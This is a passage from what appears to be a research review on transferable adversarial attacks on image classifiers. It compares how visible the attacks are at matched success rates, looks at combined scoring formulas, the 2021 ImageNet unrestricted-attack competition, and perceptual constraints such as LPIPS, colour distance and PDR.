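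The team then compared ST with three attacks that others had designed to be transferable and inconspicuous. CAME places the perturbation using maps of the regions that matter to several classifiers. PS Attack uses a precomputed estimate of how much change people will tolerate at each point, and TESSER smooths the perturbation. TESSER works only with vision transformers, so all the attacks used a ViT-B/16 surrogate. The scores are for a success rate of about 63%, and lower is better for both metrics.

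| Attack | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| TESSER | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| CAME | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| ST with MDCSMEF | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| ST with OPS | 0.042 | 4.83 |

ST with OPS has about a quarter of CAME's LPIPS. OPS probably accounts for most of that lead, because ST lowered LPIPS by only 7% on average on this surrogate at 16/255. If ST did about the same for OPS at 63% success, plain OPS would have an LPIPS of about 0.045, still far ahead of the three specialized attacks. The table therefore supports the team's argument about strong attacks better than it supports ST, their wrapper. ST with MDCSMEF is ahead of TESSER by only 0.04 on NIQE, and without an interval we can't tell which is better.

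### Weaknesses in the evidence

The reported success rate counts the surrogate as one of eight models, whereas Zhao and colleagues leave it out, on the ground that success there is "not relevant to transferability". If PGD always fools the surrogate, its average over the seven unseen models is

$$\frac{8\times 31.98-100}{7}\approx 22.3\% .$$

Matching the attacks at 32% success therefore means matching them at about 22% on unseen models. Some of that 22% could come from photographs that the target models already misclassified before the attack, because Dai and colleagues don't describe filtering these out.

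Including the surrogate does not change any ranking if every attack always fools it, because it then adds the same 100% to every average. At small budgets, some attacks may not always fool it. An attack that fools the surrogate on only 80% of images and averages 32% overall would have a 25% success rate against the unseen models, three points higher than PGD. Separate curves for the surrogate and the unseen models would show whether this affects the rankings.

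They chose the penalty strength separately for each base attack, from 0.25 for PGD to 3.9 for OPS, using the value that gave the best visibility metrics on the same 1,000 images used for the final results. Tuning one number on 1,000 images can't cause much overfitting, but the plain attacks got no comparable tuning of their step size or momentum, so part of ST's gain may come from having a setting to tune. Tuning both the penalty strength and the baselines on a separate set of photographs would give a more reliable estimate of the gain.

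The team's comparison also includes its own work: ST and the shrinking step size in MDCSMEF, which four of its members published earlier in 2026. Other groups developed the other strong attacks, and the strongest, OPS, provides independent support for the general argument.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the images on people in a controlled study, and they call human-subject studies the natural next step. This omission matters less for comparisons like MDCSMEF at 6/255 against MI-FGSM at 22/255, where the lower cap alone guarantees a much smaller change. It matters more for ST's gains on the strong attacks, which are a few percent on most metrics and could easily be invisible to people.

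### Where the two teams disagree

Zhao and colleagues found that nearly every transfer attack is more perceptible than PGD at a fixed budget of 16/255. Dai's team found that stronger attacks are less perceptible than PGD when the success rate is fixed at 32%. Both findings can hold for an attack that uses more of its budget than PGD and transfers much better. In Dai's table, PGD has the lowest LPIPS, which confirms the fixed-budget finding.

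Both teams also hold that the L-infinity cap is not a sufficient measure of visibility, but they disagree about what the fixed-budget result means. Zhao's team reads it as a sign that transfer attacks "sacrifice imperceptibility for improving transferability". The other team holds that an attacker who switches from PGD to a stronger method doesn't have to sacrifice anything, because the stronger method can run at a smaller budget.

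Zhao's measurements at 8/255 and 16/255 provide an independent but rough test. At 8/255, the input augmentation family averages 80.0% success against DenseNet-121, close to PGD's 79.6% at 16/255, so the two can be compared without interpolation. Its LPIPS is 0.067, compared with 0.175 for PGD. For each of the other families, the table gives an estimated range for the LPIPS at which it would match PGD's success. The upper end of the range comes from linear interpolation between the two budgets. The lower end comes from interpolating the logarithms of LPIPS and of the odds of success, which allows for curvature.

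| Family | LPIPS when matched to PGD on DenseNet-121 (79.6% success) | LPIPS when matched to PGD on the vision transformer (21.2% success) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at 16/255 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Gradient stabilization | 0.168 to 0.206 | 0.143 to 0.153 |
| Input augmentation | 0.067 | 0.087 to 0.093 |
| Feature disruption | 0.168 to 0.197 | 0.093 to 0.095 |
| Surrogate refinement | 0.095 to 0.115 | Below 0.074 |
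| Generative modelling | 0.165 to 0.218 | 0.128 to 0.130 |

On the vision transformer, all five families match PGD's success with a lower LPIPS, as expected from the argument for matched success. On DenseNet-121, only input augmentation and surrogate refinement clearly do. The ranges for the other three include PGD's 0.175, so two budgets are too few to tell whether they do better or worse than PGD. These are family averages, and individual attacks may differ, but they suggest that the advantage of stronger attacks depends on the target.

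These results also show that the attack with the best transfer at a fixed budget is not always the least visible at matched success. The generative family transfers best to the vision transformer at 16/255, but when the attacks are matched to PGD's success rate, it is more visible than three other families. An attack whose success rises steeply with the budget can be ahead of others at large budgets and behind them at small ones.

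Calling the trade-off between success and visibility an artifact also goes too far. For each attack, including OPS, a larger budget increases both success and visibility under any evaluation protocol, so an attacker limited to one method faces a real trade-off. The comparison between attacks does depend on the protocol, and an attacker who can choose among methods can often get a better combination of success and visibility than one would expect from the fixed-budget table.

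### When curves cross or metrics disagree

If two curves cross, neither attack dominates the other, and researchers should report the range in which each one does better. Suppose one attack is less visible up to 60% success and the other is less visible beyond it. Resampling the photographs also gives an interval for the crossing point. If that interval runs from 40% to 80%, the data establish which attack is less visible only outside that range. Researchers who need a single answer can choose the success rate or visibility level before running the sweep, based on what the attacker needs. If they choose it afterwards, they can pick the point where their own attack looks best.

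A comparison also has to stay inside the range that both curves cover. If the weaker attack never exceeds 50% success at any budget in the sweep, its visibility at 70% success is unknown, and extrapolating would be a guess.

Metrics often rank attacks differently, even within the same table. At 16/255, MDCSMEF beats MI-FGSM on success, PSNR, LPIPS and NIQE, among others, but is worse on DISTS, FID and TOPIQ-FR, a learned full-reference metric. MDCSMEF therefore does not dominate MI-FGSM under the strict definition if all of these metrics count. Dai and colleagues sometimes claim dominance where they also write that an attack is better on "most" metrics or over "most" of the sweep, which is a weaker result and should not be called dominance.

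Researchers can choose a few metrics in advance and claim that one attack dominates another only when every metric favors it by more than the resampling error. A metric with a known bias, such as FID when Inception v3 is the surrogate or a target, shouldn't be enough to block the claim. Some researchers instead combine success and visibility into one score, as in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), which hides the disagreement between metrics without resolving it.

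When the remaining metrics conflict, researchers can use the operating curves to choose a fair set of images for people to judge. They pick the budgets at which the two attacks have the same success rate, perturb the same photographs with each attack, and add the clean originals. Participants then judge each attack at the strength it needs to reach that success rate, instead of at a shared cap that may be twice what one attack needs.

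## Combining success and visibility in one score, or changing the constraint

A contest has to rank its entries, but operating curves that cross don't give a single ranking. Some researchers merge success and visibility into one score. Others keep the usual table of success rates but replace the L-infinity cap with a limit that follows human vision more closely. Both approaches require deciding how much visibility counts, and this choice can change which attack ranks first.

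### A reward that shrinks with distance

*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* scores an attack image by image. An image that fails to fool the target earns nothing, and an image that succeeds earns a reward that shrinks as it moves away from the original:

$$S_{\text{total}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x'_n)\neq y_n\big]\cdot R\big(D(x_n,x'_n)\big)$$

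Here g is the target model, D is the distance between the two images, and R converts that distance into a reward. For attacks with an L-infinity budget, D is the L-infinity distance on the 0 to 255 scale and R(ε) is 1/ε. An image that fools the target with a change of 4 gets a reward of 0.25, and one that requires a change of 16 gets 0.0625. The total equals the success rate multiplied by the average reward of the successful images.

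The paper justifies 1/ε on the grounds that images with smaller perturbations look much better. That is a reason to use a function that decreases with ε, but many functions do. With 1/ε, one success at a budget of 8 counts as much as two at 16.

In the 23-attack benchmark, plain PGD fooled DenseNet-121 on 53.9% of images at a budget of 8, and the generative attack CDA fooled it on 99.2% at a budget of 16. The table shows each result's score under three different rewards.

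| Reward R(ε) | PGD at a budget of 8 | CDA at a budget of 16 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/ε | 0.539 × 0.125 = 0.067 | 0.992 × 0.0625 = 0.062 | PGD |
| 1/√ε | 0.539 × 0.354 = 0.191 | 0.992 × 0.25 = 0.248 | CDA |
| 1 − ε/32 | 0.539 × 0.75 = 0.404 | 0.992 × 0.5 = 0.496 | CDA |

With a norm budget of 16, CDA fooled the model on 1.84 times as many images as PGD did with a budget of 8. A combined score ranks CDA first if it counts a success at 8 as less than 1.84 successes at 16, and PGD first if it counts it as more. The data don't determine the right weight. A paper that uses a combined score could also report the weight at which the two attacks tie, so that readers can compare it with their own.

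If one attack has both the higher success rate and the smaller budget, any reward that decreases as the budget grows ranks it first, and the combined score adds nothing to the two separate figures. The score affects the ranking only when one attack has the higher success rate and the other has the smaller budget, and the result then depends on the weights. Reporting the separate figures also lets readers check the arithmetic. The paper lists a total of 5.68% for one baseline, DTI-FGSM, but its success rate of 57.3% multiplied by its average reward of 0.1101 gives 6.31%.

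The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of reward. Two attacks at the same L-infinity distance earn the same reward per image, even if one is visibly noisier. In the invented example of the previous section, attack A succeeded on 74% of images at 16/255 and attack B on 70%, so A has the higher total under 1/ε. If the distance is LPIPS instead, A scores 0.74/0.29 = 2.6 and B scores 0.70/0.16 = 4.4.

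Totals that use different distances are not comparable. The paper also tests attacks that restyle an image by changing the average and spread of its features inside a neural network by a factor of up to 3.5. For these attacks, the distance is that factor, so a success at a factor of 2 scores 0.5. Their totals are between 26% and 31%, compared with 5% to 11% for the L-infinity attacks. Most of this gap comes from the different units.

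### The 2021 ImageNet competition

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, a contest that Google researchers proposed in 2018, had no norm limit, so human judges had to decide what each image showed. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao et al., 2021) describes the rules of a competition at the CVPR conference in 2021 that also had no norm limit, but used automatic metrics first and human judges at the end. About a hundred teams altered ImageNet photographs, 5,000 in each of three stages, to fool target models they could not inspect.

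In the first two stages, a program computed

$$S=100\times \mathrm{Suc}\times\sqrt{1-\frac{\min(\mathrm{FID},200)}{200}}\times\sqrt{1-2\,(L-0.2)},$$

where L is the LPIPS distance, with values below 0.2 raised to 0.2 and values above 0.7 lowered to 0.7. An entry with 90% success, an FID of 50 and an LPIPS of 0.3 would score 100 × 0.9 × 0.866 × 0.894, or 69.7.

This formula is lenient towards small distortions. There is no penalty for an LPIPS up to 0.2, so reducing it from 0.2 to 0.05 doesn't improve an attack's score. Increasing LPIPS from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the score by 11%, and increasing it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the score by 29%. The organizers included LPIPS mainly to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures that classifiers already misclassify, and a lenient scale is enough for that.

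The finalists were the ten teams with the best machine scores and ten more that experts picked from further down the list. Human ratings alone decided the final. For each image that fooled the target, five people compared it with the original. They voted on whether its meaning had stayed the same and rated its quality on five levels. The final score was

$$F=\sum_{\text{successes}} M_n\cdot\frac{Q_n}{5},$$

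where M is 1 if the majority thought the meaning was unchanged and 0 otherwise, and Q is the average quality rating. The report lists level 1 as the best quality, but the formula rewards high values and the winning team treats 5 as the maximum, so the organizers presumably reversed the scale. A failed attack earned nothing, a flawless success earned 1, and a success that people could barely recognize still earned 0.2.

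The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000. It reports an average quality of 2.85, which implies a success rate of about 77.5%. The fourth-placed team fooled the target on 95.5% of images but scored only 1,816, which implies an average quality of 1.90. The winner fooled the target on about 900 fewer images but scored higher because its average quality was higher.

Human ratings and automatic metrics also ranked some teams' images differently. Dividing a team's machine score by its success rate leaves only the FID and LPIPS factors. In the second stage, these came to 0.83 for the team that eventually finished fourth and 0.75 for the team that finished second, so the fourth-placed team's images did better on the metrics. In the final, the second-placed team scored 2,114, so people must have given its images an average quality rating of at least 2.11, even if all of them fooled the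 target. The fourth-placed team's images averaged 1.90. The teams may have changed their methods between stages, so this isn't a clean test of the metrics.

### Budgets that vary from image to image

The competition winners also wrote *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, and their entry used the paper's method of choosing a separate budget for each photograph. Some photographs are close to the boundary between two categories and need only a small change, so a fixed budget of 16 distorts them more than necessary.

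The attacker cannot query the target to find the smallest budget that works, so the method splits the surrogates into two groups. It crafts the image on one group and tests it on the other, the validation models. It starts with a small budget and raises it in steps, continuing from the existing image each time, until the validation models give the true category a probability below a threshold η. The main experiments used budgets of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. The competition entry used seven budgets from 4 to 64, with η at 0.01.

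With an attack that combines momentum, random resizing and smoothing, per-image budgets raised success on an unseen model from 63.9% to 69.4% and the average reward from 0.115 to 0.136. Those rewards correspond to typical budgets of about 8.7 and 7.4. At the same average reward of 0.115, per-image budgets raised success by up to 16.1 points. This matched comparison is more informative than the combined score. However, the researchers chose η by testing which value scored best against the target model, which a real transfer attacker could not do, so the gains may be somewhat too high.

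The competition's human ratings provide a rough check. The fifth-placed team used the same three techniques, plus rotation, with a fixed budget of 16. It succeeded on 78.4% of images, about the same as the winner's 77.5%, but its average quality comes to 2.30, against the winner's 2.85. The two teams used different surrogates and settings, so per-image budgets may not account for the whole difference in quality.

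An L-infinity table has no natural row for an attack whose budget varies between photographs. Listing the attack at its largest budget makes it look far more visible than it usually is, while listing it at its average budget hides the photographs it changed most. A fair report gives the spread of budgets along with the operating curve.

### Limits based on human vision

A just-noticeable-difference map gives each position in the image its own limit, the largest change that people are likely to miss there. An attack can easily enforce this limit by clipping each value to the range from x − t to x + t, where t is the limit at that position. The L-infinity cap is the special case in which t is the same everywhere. A map might allow a change of 3 in a smooth sky and 25 in grass, so the image can exceed a cap of 16 in the grass while staying far below it in the sky. The quality of the result depends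 on the map. PS Attack, which uses a precomputed map, did badly on LPIPS at matched success.

A limit on colour distance takes more work to enforce. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) adapts the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a model, by measuring the change with CIEDE2000, added up over the image, instead of the L2 norm. The attack minimizes this distance plus a penalty for failing to fool the model, and a search sets the weight of the penalty. The attack does not cap the change in any single value.

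With the longest search, both versions fooled the attacked model on every image. The colour version looks worse than the original by the L-infinity norm, since the largest change to any value rose from 3.74 to 6.58, but better by CIEDE2000, since the colour distance fell from 54.17 to 33.00. Zhao, Liu and Larson also report that it transfers better than conventional norm-based attacks. The result is still hard to compare with others in a table at 16/255, because an attack that stops at the smallest sufficient change leaves most of that budget unused, whereas ordinary transfer attacks try to use all of it.

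CIEDE2000 is also awkward to optimize. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses the simpler CIELAB distance instead, because CIEDE2000's corrections add computation and the resulting distance is not a norm in any colour space.

LPIPS has no clipping rule because the distance depends on all the pixels together. Laidlaw and colleagues add a penalty during the attack when an image exceeds the LPIPS limit, then shrink the perturbation until the distance is within the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) instead searches for the misclassified image with the smallest LPIPS or CIEDE2000 distance from the original.

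Such attacks often transfer poorly. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* makes this criticism of the attack by Laidlaw and colleagues. It also tests ReColor, which changes an image's colours and succeeded on 89.7% of images against the surrogates but on only 9.1% against an unseen model. However, the transfer attacks in the same paper use techniques that ReColor lacks, so the comparison is unequal. Adding two of these techniques, momentum and random resizing, helped the restyling attack considerably.

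| Constraint | How the attack enforces it | Obstacle to comparison at an L-infinity cap |
|---|---|---|
| Just-noticeable-difference map | Clips each value to its own limit | Some values exceed the cap and others use little of it |
| Colour distance | Minimizes the distance, with a penalty for failure | Large changes are allowed where the colour barely shifts |
| LPIPS limit | Penalizes excess distance, then shrinks the change | An LPIPS limit has no equivalent budget in pixel values |
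| Per-image budget | Raises the budget until validation models are fooled | The budget is a distribution, not one number |

Clipping the finished images to 16/255 would make the perturbation sizes comparable, but it could weaken an attack that was not optimized under that cap. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) measured this effect outside the transfer setting in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* They capped the change to each value in attacks with an L1 budget, which limits the total change and so permits large changes to a few values. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the original success and reduced the largest change by a median of 80%. Enforcing the cap during the attack preserved up to 88 percentage points more success than clipping the finished image.

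The experiment supports using two limits at once, provided that the attack stays within both while it runs. For transfer attacks, the useful second limit would be on the total change, as Chen, Tao and colleagues recommended in 2021.

### Hiding from a checking program

*CAA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 16/255 cap and adds a requirement unrelated to human vision. Its camouflaged attack aims to have a screening program label the image correctly and the target system mislabel it after resizing and compressing it. A fine, high-frequency perturbation hides a smoother one. Resizing and JPEG compression remove much of the fine pattern, and the smoother perturbation then takes effect.

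The attack averaged 96.3% success on robust models after this preprocessing. On PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, its images scored about as well as those of other strong transfer attacks and worse than those of attacks designed to be imperceptible. "Camouflaged" therefore describes a gain in stealthiness, and the attack's success rates are not evidence that people find it harder to see. Zou and colleagues also tested a version without the final clipping, whose perturbations can exceed 16/255. They treated this version as a reference and compared only the clipped one with the baselines, so the comparison does not mix the two constraints.

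### Attacks tuned to the metric

An attack can do well on a metric that it optimizes without being any less visible. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) compares three attacks that each fooled the attacked model on at least 98% of images. PerC-AL, which minimizes colour distance, had the best colour distance (90.62) but the worst low-frequency distortion (1.59). The paper's own attack, SSAH, which restricts low-frequency changes, had the best low-frequency distortion (0.06) but a colour distance of 124.32. A paper that reported only one of these metrics could declare either attack the least visible, depending on which metric it chose.

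For transfer attacks, the best test comes from the perceptual distortion reduction framework, PDR, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*. Yang, Guo and colleagues published a journal version in 2026, but the figures below come from the 2021 preprint. PDR wraps an existing attack and maximizes

$$J(x')+\lambda_k\big(\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')-T\big),$$

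where J is the attack's usual loss and T is a target for SSIM. After each step, the weight changes to

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k-\eta\,\big(\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')-T\big),$$

where η is here the learning rate for the weight. If SSIM is below the target, the weight rises and the next step does more to repair the image. If SSIM is above it, the weight falls and the attack becomes more aggressive. The weight is separate for each photograph, so hard photographs can receive larger changes than easy ones. PDR also replaces the usual sign steps with the Adam optimizer and runs for up to 150 iterations.

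Yang and colleagues call it unfair to compare success rates at the same ε, so they ran the plain attacks at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Since PDR optimizes SSIM, a comparison at equal SSIM favours it. They also reported LPIPS, which PDR does not optimize, so LPIPS can serve as a held-out metric. The next table compares PDR at T = 0.96 with the plain attacks, interpolating between their budgets to match PDR on each metric. The target is DenseNet-121. MI-FGSM used an ensemble of three surrogates, and the other two attacks used a ResNet-50.

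| Base attack | Success with PDR (%) | Plain attack at the same SSIM (%) | Plain attack at the same LPIPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 87.2 | 57.5 | 83.2 |
| DIM | 93.6 | 46.1 | 69.5 |
| TI-DIM | 93.1 | 61.9 | 78.9 |

For MI-FGSM, PDR's advantage shrinks from about 30 points at equal SSIM to 4 at equal LPIPS, so most of the gain depends on comparing the attacks by the metric that PDR optimized. At an SSIM of about 0.958, the PDR images had an LPIPS of 0.276, while the plain MI-FGSM images had 0.151. For DIM, the advantage falls by half but is still 24 points, and for TI-DIM it falls from 31 to 14. Optimizing a reasonable metric can thus produce a real improvement, but comparing attacks by that same metric exaggerates it. Part of the remaining advantage may come from PDR's different optimizer and longer run, since the plain attacks kept the settings of their original papers.

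A held-out metric should work differently from the one the attack optimized. LPIPS is a sensible check on an attack tuned to SSIM, but another network-based metric is a weaker check on an attack tuned to LPIPS, because perturbations that fool one network-based metric can also fool another. Researchers need to choose the held-out metric before they see the results, or they can pick whichever one makes their attack look best.

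Although LPIPS is held out, it may be biased against perturbations that transfer well, which would make PDR look worse in the right-hand column than it is. With MI-FGSM, the remaining 4 points are too few to tell whether PDR helps, but a study with people could settle it.

The 2021 competition based its final ranking on people's ratings, which helped protect it from attacks optimized for the machine score. The third-placed team put LPIPS into its attack's loss, and LPIPS was also part of the machine score that helped teams qualify, so this could have helped the team reach the final.
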